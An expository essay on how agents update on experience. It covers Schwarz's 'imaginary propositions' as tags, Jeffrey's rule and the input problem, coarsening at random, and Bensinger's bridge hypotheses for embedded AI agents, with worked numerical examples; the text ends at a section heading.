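If experiences are brain states, anyone who looks into the bucket becomes certain that they are in a particular brain state. But looking into the bucket doesn't reveal a brain state, just as seeing colours didn't teach Aristotle about neurons. David Lewis had the same worry: "Making discoveries in neurophysiology is not so easy!" If the person instead becomes certain of a phenomenal fact that no physical fact settles, then such facts exist and physicalism is false.

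Physicalists often reply that the person does learn a fact about their brain, but under an unfamiliar mode of presentation. Schwarz grants that one piece of information can come in several forms. Anyone who knows the rules of chess already has all the information needed to work out the best move, so telling them the move only puts that information in a more useful form. But someone who wrongly believes that seeing a bucket is brain state Y will conclude that they are in state Y when they see one. They can't correct this mistake just by thinking, because they lack information about their brain.

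In 2006, Schwarz proposed that the person becomes certain of being in whatever state bucket-like things normally cause and that normally makes people believe there is a bucket nearby. In *More on what we learn from experience*, he described this as a kind of functionalism even about the phrase "this experience", and admitted that it sounded weird. On this view, it is incoherent to suppose that zebras might normally cause experiences that feel like seeing a bucket, without trick glasses or rewired brains. By 2018 he had a different answer, which he reached through Richard Jeffrey's attempt to do without certainty.

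### Jeffrey conditionalization and the input problem

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) recounts Jeffrey's example of someone looking at a piece of cloth by candlelight. The observer changes their probabilities for green, blue and violet, but need not become certain of any proposition about how the cloth looks. In Schwarz's example from *Imaginary Foundations* (2018), a glimpse of a tablecloth in a poorly lit room leaves the observer with probability 0.6 for green and 0.4 for blue.

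Jeffrey's rule carries such a change through to everything else. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be propositions of which exactly one is true, and let x₁, …, xₙ be their new probabilities. Then for any proposition A,

Pnew(A) = Σᵢ Pold(A | Eᵢ) · xᵢ

If the observer thinks a green cloth is linen with probability 0.9 and a blue cloth is linen with probability 0.4, the new probability of linen is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. Strict conditionalization is the special case in which one of the xᵢ is 1. *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (2022) states an equivalent condition called rigidity, which requires the probability of A given each Eᵢ to stay the same. The glimpse changes the observer's opinion about the colour, but not about how likely a green cloth is to be linen.

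The rule does not specify where 0.6 and 0.4 come from. Rudolf Carnap raised this *input problem* in letters to Jeffrey in 1957. He had considered a similar rule himself but abandoned it because he could not solve the problem.

The right response to an experience depends on what the observer already believes, so a type of experience has no fixed probabilities of its own. The same glimpse of a tablecloth, for example, shouldn't always lead to a probability of 0.6 that it is green. Someone who knows that all the other tablecloths in the house are blue should end up less confident of green than someone who knows nothing about them. Someone who thinks a crew is filming a rain scene outside should treat the sight of rain as weaker evidence that it is raining.

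Perhaps, then, the experience should multiply the odds on green by a fixed factor, so that the old probabilities affect the new ones. Suppose the first glimpse raises the probability of green from 0.3 to 0.6. The odds go from 3:7 to 3:2, a factor of 3.5. A second glimpse from the same spot in the same light would then raise the probability to 0.84, and a third to about 0.95. The observer could become nearly certain of the colour just by repeating the same glimpse. Daniel Garber used repeated experiences to argue against a solution proposed by Hartry Field.

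Intuitively, the second glimpse should barely count because it is just like the first. An equally inconclusive but different glimpse, perhaps from another angle, should count for more. To weigh the glimpses this way, the observer has to compare the two experiences, but a probability of 0.6 for green doesn't record what the first was like. The observer would have that record if each experience made them certain of a proposition that identified it, but Jeffrey introduced his rule to avoid such propositions.

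Other repairs do not fully solve the problem. Brian Skyrms pointed out that strict conditionalization can imitate Jeffrey's rule if the observer becomes certain of a proposition such as "I am now 60 percent confident that the cloth is green", but this does not explain why 60 percent was the right response to the glimpse. James Hawthorne let the new probabilities depend on the old probabilities and on both past and present experiences. This handles the repeated glimpse, but the observer's current beliefs and new experience are then no longer enough to determine the next beliefs.

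Schwarz concludes that without an answer to the input problem, Jeffrey's rule adds almost nothing to the demand that probabilities be consistent. A theorem in *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot* supports him. If there are countably many possible states and each starts with a positive probability, Jeffrey's rule can lead from the old probabilities to any new ones, because the observer can treat each state as its own Eᵢ. For example, the rule allows a chemist who sees litmus paper turn red to conclude that Johannes Kepler poisoned Tycho Brahe.

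### From sensor models to tags

To find out what is missing, Schwarz asks how an engineer would design a robot that searches for mushrooms. Its light receptors produce an electrical signal S, but many arrangements of the environment produce the same signal. A small cube nearby can look like a large one farther away, and a red cube in white light can look like a white cube in red light.

The engineer could program the robot to respond to S with fixed probabilities for these arrangements, based on how often each one accompanies S. But then each new signal would erase what the robot had learned before. *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* illustrates this problem with an animal that has put a snake-like stick in a patch of grass, worries that something has removed it, and comes back to check. If the animal receives a stimulus that either a snake or a snake-like stick would produce, it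 should conclude that the stick is still there, even if snakes are the more common cause of that stimulus elsewhere.

A *sensor model* fixes the probabilities in the other direction. It gives the probability π(S | Eᵢ) of each signal for each possible state of the environment, and the robot combines this with its old probabilities:

Pnew(Eᵢ) = π(S | Eᵢ) · Pold(Eᵢ) / Σⱼ π(S | Eⱼ) · Pold(Eⱼ)

This is Bayes' law again, with the sensor model as a noisy bridge rule from states to signals. The sensor model also removes an ambiguity in "60 percent green". *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) contrasts Jeffrey's rule, where the agent adjusts to the new probabilities, with Judea Pearl's rule, where it combines the new evidence with the old. Suppose an agent starts with probability 0.3 for green, and its evidence favours green over the alternatives by 0.6 to 0.4. Under Jeffrey's rule, its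 new probability for green is 0.6. Under Pearl's rule, which the sensor model follows, 0.6 and 0.4 are likelihoods, so the new probability is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28), or about 0.39.

A robot should also be able to learn that its sensors behave oddly in fog, so Schwarz moves the sensor model into the robot's main probability function, where evidence can change it. That function now assigns probabilities to signals as well as to claims about mushrooms and cubes, so the robot can conditionalize on the signal S and no longer needs Jeffrey's rule.

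But S is a complicated electrochemical event, and a robot looking for mushrooms shouldn't need to know electrochemistry. The robot needs something in its probability space that becomes certain when S arrives, and Schwarz's solution is to use a bare tag, such as "A" or "B", instead of a description of S. He calls these tags *imaginary propositions*, by analogy with imaginary numbers, and calls propositions about the world *real*.

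The construction has three parts:

1. Let W be the set of possible worlds the robot distinguishes, and let I be a set of tags, one for each signal it can receive. The robot assigns probabilities to pairs ⟨w, i⟩ of a world and a tag. With three possible colours of cloth and two signals, there are six pairs.
2. A function ρ takes each signal to its tag, and different signals get different tags. This function belongs to the robot's wiring, and the robot need have no beliefs about it. If an engineer fits new receptors with different electrical outputs, ρ has to change, but the robot's database might not.
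3. When S arrives, the robot conditionalizes on ρ(S). It gives probability 0 to every pair with any other tag and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.

A real proposition such as "the cloth is green" corresponds to all the pairs whose world has a green cloth, whatever the tag. So no real proposition implies a tag or follows from one. To conclude anything about the world from a tag, the robot needs what Schwarz calls external bridge principles, which the robot holds as prior conditional probabilities such as P(tag A | green). On Schwarz's account, then, a bridge rule is part of the agent's prior. For the four-bit program, each row of the table of rules would correspond to a different choice of these probabilities.

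### The tablecloth again

Schwarz's robot starts by assigning probability 1/3 to each of red, green and blue. It gives the tag it is about to receive a probability of 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if the cloth is red or blue. The total probability of the tag is therefore 1/3 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/6. After the glance, green has probability (1/3 × 1/4)/(1/6) = 1/2, and red and blue have 1/4 each.

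When the robot looks again from the same place, it already expects the same tag with high probability, whatever the colour of the cloth. All three likelihoods are now close to 1, so the second glance hardly changes its beliefs about the colour. If the robot had taken a different view that favoured green just as strongly and was independent of the first, the original likelihoods would apply again, and the probability of green would rise to 2/3.

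| Colour | Before looking | Chance of the tag | After one glance | After an identical second glance | After an independent second view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | about 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | about 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Blue | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | about 1/4 | 1/6 |

The robot can tell an identical glance from an independent one because its probabilities cover tags at different times as well as colours. Its probabilities for the colours alone are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in either case, so they are not enough to predict how it will update. Schwarz's diagnosis of the input problem is that what an agent should believe next depends on its probabilities for tags, as well as on its experience and its beliefs about the world.

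Jeffrey's rule also fits this approach. If we ignore the tags, the robot's beliefs about the cloth change as Jeffrey described, with x₁ = P(green | tag) and so on. In a finite space, this always works for some real propositions, because in the worst case the robot can use the individual worlds.

A similar account applies to the dilemma about the bucket. Someone who looks inside becomes certain of a tag. The tag is not the proposition that they are in brain state X, so they don't learn any neurophysiology by looking. It is also not a phenomenal fact beyond the physical ones, so physicalism can still be true.

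No brain could run this model exactly. An eye with a million receptors, each able to distinguish ten kinds of light, has 10 to the power of 1,000,000 possible patterns, and no brain could store what each implies about the world. *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* therefore suggests that the tags go with the output of earlier processing, which has already picked out edges, shapes and colours. The brain may even use a single best guess about the scene as the signal. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal, even to people who have measured them. If the guess "one line is longer" is the signal, someone who has measured the lines can take in that guess without believing it. They become certain of its tag and conclude from their background knowledge that the lines are equal.

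### What Mary learns

In a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, a scientist named Mary knows every physical fact about colour and colour vision but has never seen a colour. When she finally sees something red, she seems to learn something new, and many philosophers have taken this to show that some facts are not physical.

Schwarz shows how a purely physical Mary could be in this position. Let X be the physical state that red things typically cause in people, and let I_R be the tag that goes with X in her own cognitive system. Because the tag is not a description of X, she can't work out from physics that the two go together, and her probability for I_R given X may be far below 1. When somebody shows her a coloured chip without naming its colour, she becomes certain of I_R and can exclude all the possibilities with other tags, but she still can't tell that she is in state X. If somebody tells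 her instead that she will be in state X tomorrow, she doesn't know which tag to expect.

So when Mary sees red, she does exclude possibilities that no amount of physics would have excluded for her. But they are possibilities in her probability space, which has a dimension that the world lacks. Schwarz suggests that most of us are in a similar position and mistake this extra dimension for a special realm of phenomenal facts. This would also explain why someone reading a book feels able to rule out that they are skiing then. When they imagine skiing, it comes with its own tags, which are incompatible with the tags that go with reading. Lewis thought that physicalists had to reject this intuition.

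The explanation removes one reason for believing in non-physical phenomenal facts, since a purely physical Mary would be just as tempted to think that she had discovered one. It doesn't prove physicalism, because a dualist can accept that Mary's brain uses tags and add that there are phenomenal facts as well.

Haze (2023) extends this idea in *Modal Inertness and the Zombie Argument*. If "I am seeing this" expresses a tag rather than describing the world, then adding it or its negation to a description of a possible world should always give another description of a possible world, as long as the result doesn't contradict itself. A zombie world would then be possible, but only in the sense that the words "nobody has experiences" add nothing to its physical description. Haze can therefore accept that zombies are possible and deny that this refutes physicalism. If a defender of the zombie argument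 replies that "someone is conscious" does describe the world, Haze answers that our feeling of certainty attaches to the tag and gives us no reason to believe the descriptive claim. Readers who are surer that they are conscious than they are of any theory about tags will find this answer hard to accept.

### Are the tags beliefs, and are they certain?

Schwarz reserves the word "belief" for real propositions, because beliefs can be true or false and a tag doesn't describe the world. The probabilities involving tags encode how the agent's beliefs would change. If a robot gives more probability to "mushroom and tag A" than to "no mushroom and tag A", then receiving the signal for A would make it think a mushroom is more likely than not.

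One could instead count a tag as true whenever its signal arrives. The robot would then have beliefs about electrochemistry, but in a form it could not translate into chemical terms. *Imaginary Foundations* does not take this option because the update works without it. In a 2019 comment on his announcement of the paper, however, Schwarz allowed that one may see tags as "primitive modes of presentations" of experiences. This is surprising, since he had argued in 2006 that modes of presentation don't help. The two positions may be compatible, because although an agent that wrongly links a tag to brain state Y will still conclude that it is in state Y, the mistake now lies in its prior conditional probabilities and not in what the experience made certain.

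If the tags have no content, it may seem mysterious how they could justify a belief. Gładziejewski (2017), in *The Evidence of the Senses*, traces this worry to Wilfrid Sellars. A sensory state without content does not seem able to support a belief, while one with content seems to need support itself. Gładziejewski answers with a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its model of the world when the predictions fail. The input represents nothing, but it can still count against a model that predicted something else. Schwarz similarly replies that conditionalization isn't an argument from premises to a conclusion, and that the agent doesn't need to put the tag into words or treat it as a reason.

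François Kammerer doubts that people have the certainty the model requires. He points out that people sometimes mistake a sudden cold sensation for pain, that they think their visual field is more detailed than it is, and that some philosophers deny having phenomenal experiences at all. In *Kammerer on acquaintance and certainty*, Schwarz replies that most such mistakes are about how to classify an experience, much as someone can know exactly what gnocchi are made of and still be unsure whether they count as pasta. Someone who sees 14 pens on a desk may think there are 15, even though seeing 15 would have been a different experience. He adds that the philosophers deny that anything fits a particular theoretical description, and the model doesn't make anyone certain that something does.

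He concedes more about patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. The half that controls speech might not know whether the other half is experiencing red. His model can't explain this uncertainty, so he answers that people work only roughly like the ideal agent.

According to *Certainty and our sense of acquaintance with experiences*, Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson accept most of Schwarz's picture but think the brain gives such propositions high probability rather than full certainty. This fits the psychological evidence better but brings back Carnap's question. If a signal raises the probability of its tag only to 0.95, the agent has to use Jeffrey's rule on the tags, and something has to determine that 0.95 is the right number. A fixed number for each signal would again run into the trouble with repeated glances, unless the agent had another way to recognise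 that it had received the signal before.

### The burden on the priors

The model allows a robot to start with a high probability for its "red" tag given blue litmus paper. If that robot looked at red paper and conditionalized correctly, it would become confident that the paper was blue. The updating rule is only as good as the prior conditional probabilities, which it does not supply.

Schwarz does not dispute this. He says that the same is true of every theory on which agents conditionalize, and that his at least lets agents correct their bridge principles. A robot that has learned that the light in a room is red will read the same tag differently from then on. But it learns this by means of other bridge principles, and at the start it must have some that no experience has given it. So there must be constraints on an agent's first probabilities that go beyond consistency, and Schwarz lists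 three places where they might come from:

- They may be basic norms of rationality that have no further explanation.
- They may be part of what it takes to have a belief at all. Perhaps a brain state is a belief about red things only if red things normally cause it.
- They may reflect objective chances. If circumstances C obtain 90 percent of the time when S arrives, an agent without other relevant evidence would be justified in assigning probability 0.9 to C given the tag for S.

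He doesn't choose between them. The appeal to chance gives definite numbers, but an agent that doesn't yet know how its sensors relate to the world can't look them up. The appeal may be more useful to an engineer judging the robot from outside than to the robot itself. If having a belief requires suitable links to its causes, wildly deviant robots are impossible, because a blue-for-red robot's state would not be the belief that the paper is blue. This requirement rules out wholesale error, but a robot's rule could still be slightly wrong.

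The constraints also have to deal with a possibility Schwarz discussed in 2006, in which everyone's experiences run two hours late, so that people eating breakfast have the experience of being asleep. On the 2018 account, an agent can conceive of this because any tag can go with any world. But perception would be useless to an agent that took such worlds seriously, so a well-functioning agent gives them almost no probability from the start.

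Gładziejewski similarly concedes that a sensory signal justifies a belief only if the perceiver's prior knowledge was itself justified. He hopes to remove this condition by arguing that perceivers with different starting points will converge as they learn. Convergence would make the starting point matter less in the long run, but an agent also has to act on its first experiences.

### When the choice of words is evidence

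Tags also matter when an agent's evidence is one of its own thoughts, because the agent could update on the thought's content or on the fact that the thought occurred. Suppose an agent believes a lamp is equally likely to be red, orange or blue. It then looks at the lamp and thinks "warm colour". If it updates on the content of this thought, it rules out blue and assigns red and orange a probability of 1/2 each.

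Suppose also that this agent always thinks "warm colour" when the lamp is orange and never does when it is blue. When the lamp is red, it thinks "warm colour" half the time and "red" the other half. The probability that the lamp is red and the agent thinks "warm colour" is then 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the probability that the lamp is orange and the agent thinks "warm colour" is 1/3. So if the agent thinks "warm colour", it should assign probability 1/3 to red and 2/3 to orange. The agent could have thought the more specific word "red" but did not, which is evidence against red.

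These numbers are the same as in the Monty Hall puzzle, where a contestant picks one of three doors and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door without the car behind it. The contestant's door corresponds to red, and the other closed door to orange. Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, explain such puzzles by distinguishing two spaces. The *naive space* contains only the possible facts, such as the three positions of the car. The *sophisticated space* also contains what the agent might observe or hear in each case. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer, and the question is when conditioning in the naive space does too.

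The answer is a condition called *coarsening at random*, which Heitjan and Rubin introduced in 1991. Let U be the set of worlds in which a report is true. The condition requires that

P(report | w) = P(report | w′) for all worlds w and w′ in U

Naive conditioning is correct only if the report is equally likely in every world in which it is true. Learning the report then rules out the worlds outside U and leaves the relative probabilities of the worlds within U unchanged, as naive conditioning does. In the lamp example, the probability of thinking "warm colour" is 1 if the lamp is orange and 1/2 if it is red, so the condition fails. The condition holds automatically if no two possible reports can be true in the same world. For example, an agent that could think only "warm colour" or "blue", and was always right, could safely update on the content of its thoughts.

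When reports overlap, the condition may be impossible to meet. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which somebody rolls a die and reveals only that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, choosing at random if both are true. If the report is {1, 2, 3, 4}, naive conditioning gives a roll of 3 the probability 1/4, but the correct figure is 1/6. No other way of choosing would make naive conditioning correct for both reports. Since a roll of 1 always leads to the first report and a roll of 6 always leads to the second, a roll of 3 would always have to lead to both, but only one report is given.

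Jeffrey's rule doesn't avoid the difficulty. Grünwald and Halpern prove that it gives the right answer in the naive space only if a generalised version of the condition holds. In some cases where Jeffrey's rule doesn't apply, a popular alternative is to change the old probabilities as little as possible to fit the new information, but this gives the right answer only in trivial cases.

If the world model consists of complete states s, a bridge rule satisfies coarsening at random when P(E | s) is the same for every state in which the evidence E can occur. Every strict rule satisfies this condition, but noisy rules usually don't. When a rule doesn't, an agent that only rules out states in which the evidence is impossible, instead of using the full likelihood formula, will get the wrong answer.

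Schwarz's pairs of worlds and tags form a sophisticated space. Exactly one tag becomes certain at a time, so the tags never overlap. An agent that conditionalizes on the tag for its thought "warm colour" will therefore reach 1/3 and 2/3, as long as its prior conditional probabilities are right. The same holds if the brain passes on a single guess about the scene. The agent should update on having received the guess "snake", not on there being a snake, using the probability of that guess given a snake and given a stick.

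To do this, the agent needs to know what else it might have thought. Grünwald and Halpern warn that it is often unclear what the sophisticated space contains, and that people may realise only afterwards that they needed one. For example, an agent may have no idea how often it would describe a red lamp as "warm". If q is the chance that it would, the probability of red after the thought is q/(1 + q), which ranges from 0 if it never describes a red lamp that way to 1/2 if it always does. The naive answer of 1/2 is therefore the highest probability for red that the agent could justify.

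## Treating the translation rule as an uncertain hypothesis

An agent that doesn't know how often it would think "warm colour" about a red lamp can assign probabilities to the possible values of that frequency, q. If it considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, the average is 1/2, and the probability that the lamp is red, given the thought, is 1/3. If the lamp then turns out to be red, the agent's average for q rises to 2/3, because high values of q made this outcome more likely. Bensinger proposed in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* that an agent should learn the links between its evidence and the world in this way.

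### One observation, two beliefs

The agent starts with a probability for each pair of a physical hypothesis H and a bridge hypothesis (an uncertain bridge rule) B, and updates all of them by Bayes' law:

P(H, B | E) = P(E | H, B) · P(H, B) / P(E)

The agent computes P(E | H, B) using the formula for a fixed rule, with B as the rule. It then finds the new probability of H by adding up the new probabilities of all pairs that contain H, and finds the new probability of B in the same way.

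Suppose the four-bit program gives probability 0.8 to the rule that states beginning with 11 realise "I see red" and 0.2 to the rule that states ending with 11 do. H1, under which all 16 states are equally likely, and H2, under which the first bit is always 1, still have probability 1/2 each. If the program treats the rule and the hypothesis as independent, it can multiply their probabilities to get the prior for each rule-hypothesis pair.

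| Pair | Prior | Likelihood of "I see red" | Prior × likelihood | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, begins 11 | 0.4 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 2/7 |
| H2, begins 11 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 4/7 |
| H1, ends 11 | 0.1 | 1/4 | 0.025 | 1/14 |
| H2, ends 11 | 0.1 | 1/4 | 0.025 | 1/14 |

The products add up to 0.35, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. A single thought has raised the probability of H2 from 0.5 to 4/7 + 1/14 = 9/14, or about 0.64, and the probability of the "begins 11" rule from 0.8 to 2/7 + 4/7 = 6/7, or about 0.86. The rule became more probable because the thought's probability, averaged over the two hypotheses, is 3/8 under this rule and only 1/4 under the other rule.

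Updating under each rule separately gives H2 a probability of 2/3 or 1/2. The correct average weights these by the new probabilities of the rules, 6/7 and 1/7. Using the old weights, 0.8 and 0.2, saves work but gives 0.633, which is slightly too low.

After the update, the two questions are no longer independent. H2 has probability 2/3 if the "begins 11" rule is right and 1/2 if it is wrong, so anything the program later learns about the rule will also change the probability it assigns to H2. If it discovered that states ending 11 realise the thought, that probability would fall back to 1/2.

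The questions are often not independent. A rule that mentions neurons makes no sense in a world without neurons, so in general the agent needs a prior for B given each H. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Nate Soares, describes the task as using sensory data to infer a universe that embeds and computes the agent. A physical hypothesis alone doesn't complete this task, because it doesn't specify which part of the universe is having the agent's thoughts.

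### Cai's two hypotheses

Bensinger illustrates the proposal with Cai, the agent that believes it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid. Cai has seen sixteen patches of cyan, yellow and magenta, in the order CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY. It supposes that each group of four shows its four neighbours at one moment, in the order below, left, above, right. It can't see the corner tiles, but it can infer their contents from what later moves into view.

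Two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge rule | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, gray looks magenta | The same, except that a gray tile above Cai looks cyan |
| Laws of the grid | Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white and a gray one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile | Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes |
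| Grid now | Bottom row and Cai black, upper-right corner gray, all other tiles white | The same, but with the upper-left corner gray too |

Hypothesis B's bridge rule is one clause longer than A's, but its physics is three clauses shorter. The second cyan patch in the third group, CYCM, shows why. It came from the tile above Cai. Under A, that tile was black at the time, so the physics needs laws that turn white tiles black and back again. Under B, the tile was gray but looked cyan, and black tiles never change.

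The two hypotheses also differ about the present grid and how it will change. Bensinger notes that they therefore predict different experiences, so Cai may be able to choose between them by waiting. Until then, its choice depends on how plausible it considered each pair at the start.

### The apricot and the world of patches

Simplifying the physics at the expense of more complex bridge rules can go too far. Bensinger imagines a universe that consists of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. Such a bridge can fit any history. As with Putnam's rock, the explanation comes almost entirely from the mapping rather than the physical object.

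A perfect fit to the past does not make the apricot probable. There are 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, possible sequences of sixteen patches in three colours, and each has an apricot bridge that fits it. If Cai divided its belief in the apricot evenly among these bridges, only one part in 43 million of that belief would remain after the sixteen patches. The apricot can mislead only an agent whose prior favours the bridge that happens to fit, or one that chooses its bridge after seeing the data and does not account for how many others it could have chosen.

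The opposite mistake is to insist on a very simple bridge. An agent that does so will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its mental states, because the bridge can then be as simple as "x exists if and only if I experience x". In Cai's case, the world would be made of coloured patches. It would have no corner tiles, since Cai never sees them, and the laws of physics would have to produce the irregular order of the patches without hidden causes.

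Bensinger does not say how to weigh the complexity of a bridge hypothesis against that of a physical hypothesis. His follow-up, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, lists this among the proposal's drawbacks, since a designer who permanently separates the two kinds of hypothesis may penalise one too heavily. He also calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward", but he keeps them because an agent without any would collect visual data and then throw it away.

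### Hard-coded rules

A designer could avoid all this by building in one rule with no uncertainty, which Bensinger calls a bridge axiom. But he points out that making the agent certain doesn't make its designers any better informed. If they choose the wrong rule, the agent can't correct it by conditionalization, because a rule with probability 1 keeps that probability whatever the agent observes.

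Suppose that H2 is true, that states beginning 11 realise "I see red", and that the machine enters a new random state at each moment. The program will then see red half the time. If its designer has hard-coded the "ends 11" rule, H1 and H2 both predict red only a quarter of the time. Because they make the same wrong prediction, the program's probability for H2 stays at 1/2 forever. The rule "states beginning 0" would be worse, because a single red experience would refute H2 even though it is true.

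Even a small amount of doubt would save the program. If it gives the "begins 11" rule a prior of only 0.01 and the "ends 11" rule 0.99, the true pair starts at 0.005. Each red experience doubles that pair's odds against the other three, and each moment without red multiplies them by 2/3. The true pair's probability is about 0.61 after 40 moments, 20 of them red, and more than 0.999 after 100 moments, 50 of them red. Bensinger says that designers would have to hope for such a quick correction when an agent's bridge predictions are mistaken. That hope is reasonable here, but only because the candidates included the right rule and the wrong one made different predictions.

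A correct rule can also become wrong. If an engineer rewires the camera so that it sets the last two bits instead of the first two, a program that still relies on "begins 11" will draw conclusions about the wrong half of its state. Bensinger thinks that a framework that works for one kind of brain might fail to predict what an agent would experience after extending its visual cortex onto new hardware. An agent considering such a change needs rules that cover hardware it doesn't yet have. For the four-bit program, the rule could be "begins 11 while the camera sets the first two bits, ends 11 while it sets the last two". This requires the world model to include the wiring.

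Some hardware changes end experience. According to a comment under *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, a complete bridge hypothesis for an agent that can die should specify which physical states come with no experience. The agent can never confirm this part by being in one of those states, because it can't update after dying. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as what happens to similar agents.

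### Looking at the hardware

Cai's rule connects its experiences to the tiles around it. Bensinger wants an agent to have bridge hypotheses about its own hardware as well. In his account, a hypothesis might be that an experience is identical to a physical state, that one causes the other, or only that they occur together. It can also connect a decision to the behaviour that follows, or one sense to another, as in "I see yellow whenever I taste isoamyl acetate", a compound that tastes of banana.

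An agent can test a hypothesis about which hardware state goes with an experience by examining the hardware while having that experience. In Bensinger's example, an AI looks at its transistors under a microscope and doesn't know whether a positive voltage goes with a 1 or a 0 in its visual field. Suppose it considers both equally likely and has an instrument that reads the voltage correctly 90 percent of the time. It waits until the relevant part of its visual field is a 1, then takes a reading. If the reading is positive, the probability that positive goes with 1 rises to 0.9. A second, independent reading that agrees raises it to 81/82, or about 0.99.

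The same method could settle the four-bit program's question much faster than counting red experiences. If the program sees red while a reliable instrument shows that its state is 1100, that one observation refutes the "ends 11" rule. Special instruments may not be necessary. A reader's comment on *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015) suggests that an agent's ordinary observations might already contain information about how it is embedded in its environment. For example, a computer with heat sensors might detect the heat from its own hardware.

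But an instrument reading is itself an experience, and the agent needs a bridge rule to interpret it. Bensinger makes this point about the discovery of neurons. People opened the heads of others who looked like them and saw a fine mesh through a microscope, an instrument they already believed magnified tiny things. They were relying on their eyes and visual cortex to find out what a visual cortex is. This is sensible because a mistaken rule for one sense will often conflict with what the other senses and instruments show. However, comparing them would not expose a set of mistakes that were all consistent with each other.

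### Pairs that no observation separates

Statisticians say that a quantity is *identified* if enough data of the right kind would reveal its value. The four-bit program's data identify how often it sees red, but they don't always identify which of the four pairs in the first table is correct. Only H2 with "begins 11" predicts red half the time. The other three all predict it a quarter of the time, so the frequency of red can't distinguish between them.

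With its original priors, the program becomes certain of H2 and the "begins 11" rule if it sees red half the time in the long run. If it sees red a quarter of the time, it can exclude only that pair. The other three pairs keep their prior proportions of 4 to 1 to 1, so H1 with "begins 11" settles at a probability of 2/3 and the other two at 1/6 each. Further observation of its own colour experiences will not change these probabilities.

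*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) states the general result. Let φ be what we can learn from the data, and let λ be whatever else distinguishes the hypotheses. The data are independent of λ once φ is fixed, so no dataset changes the distribution of λ given φ. Here φ is the frequency of red, and λ specifies which of the pairs with that frequency is true.

The program may still learn something about its bridge rule indirectly. Discovering that the frequency is a quarter lowers the probability of the "begins 11" rule from 0.8 to 2/3, because it excludes one of the two pairs that contain this rule. As the same paper explains, learning φ can give information about λ when the possible values of λ depend on φ. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) likewise shows that data can bear on an unidentified quantity through a prior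 that links it to an identified one. What the agent learns this way depends on the link it assumed, so two agents with different priors can continue to disagree no matter how much data they both see.

Even the program that sees red half the time became certain only because it had so few hypotheses to consider. It could also consider H3, on which the last bit is always 1 and the other three are random. H3 with the "ends 11" rule also predicts red half the time, since it is H2 with the "begins 11" rule and every string of bits written backwards. In any world model, we can relabel the states one-to-one and change the laws and the bridge rule to match without changing the probability of any observation. If the program also considers relabelled rules for its instruments, reading its own bits won't distinguish the original model from the relabelled one.

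In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) show that the worlds need not even have the same number of states. They want to build efficient simulations for testing AI agents, so they ask how much a simulation can leave out before an agent could notice. They define an *interface* as the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of the agent's actions. A world model for this interface has hidden states, probabilities of moving between them, and a probability p(y | s, a) of each outcome y in state s when the agent takes action a. These outcome probabilities are a noisy bridge rule, though the paper doesn't use that term.

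They prove that every interface has at least one world model, the one whose hidden state is the complete record of the agent's past actions and outcomes. This model is close to Bensinger's world of objects shaped like experiences. Merging two states simplifies a model without changing the interface if both states have the same outcome probabilities and the same probabilities of moving into each merged group. This is a version of the lumpability condition for Markov chains.

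In an example from Rosas and colleagues, a robot handles a deck of 13 cards and sees only whether the top card is red or black. It can move the top card to the back or shuffle the deck. A model of the deck itself needs a state for each of the 13! orders, about 6 billion. Rosas and colleagues propose a smaller model that tracks only how many red and black cards the robot has seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² states. That seems to be enough only for the first pass through the deck. If the robot keeps moving cards without shuffling, it will see the same colours again in the same order, so the model must also track that order. This still takes fewer than 2¹⁴ states, or about 16,000, and the robot could not find out by any action whether there is a deck or only a record of colours.

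One of their theorems shows that each interface has exactly one smallest model, up to relabelling, among models whose states contain only information from the past. But this model summarizes what the agent can predict, and it is the same whichever world produced the interface, so it can't be used to identify that world. Looking for the smallest model of any kind doesn't reliably lead to a physical world either. Merging states usually stops short of the smallest possible model, and the most compact representations can require negative probabilities, so their states can't be read as events that happen with some frequency.

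For some relabellings, it is plausible that two pairs with identical predictions are one hypothesis in two notations. If "gray" and "black" are only names for two of the roles that tiles play in the laws of Cai's grid, then swapping the names throughout describes the same grid. It is less plausible that the deck and the record of colours are one hypothesis, since only one of those worlds contains cards. A functionalist can also exclude some pairs without data, because a hypothesis that specifies what the camera and the printer are connected to leaves little choice about which bits realise "I see red".

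Which of the equivalent pairs is true makes no difference to an agent that only wants to predict its experiences, but it can matter a great deal to an agent that wants something in the world. Suppose Cai's designers want it to make as many tiles gray as possible, and suppose that gray and black are different materials, not just names. Cai considers hypothesis A and a version of A in which the two materials are swapped in the grid, the laws and the bridge rule. Both hypotheses predict the same patches whatever Cai does, but Cai should try to see more magenta if A is true and more cyan if the swapped version is true.

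## Weighing translation rules by the length of their description

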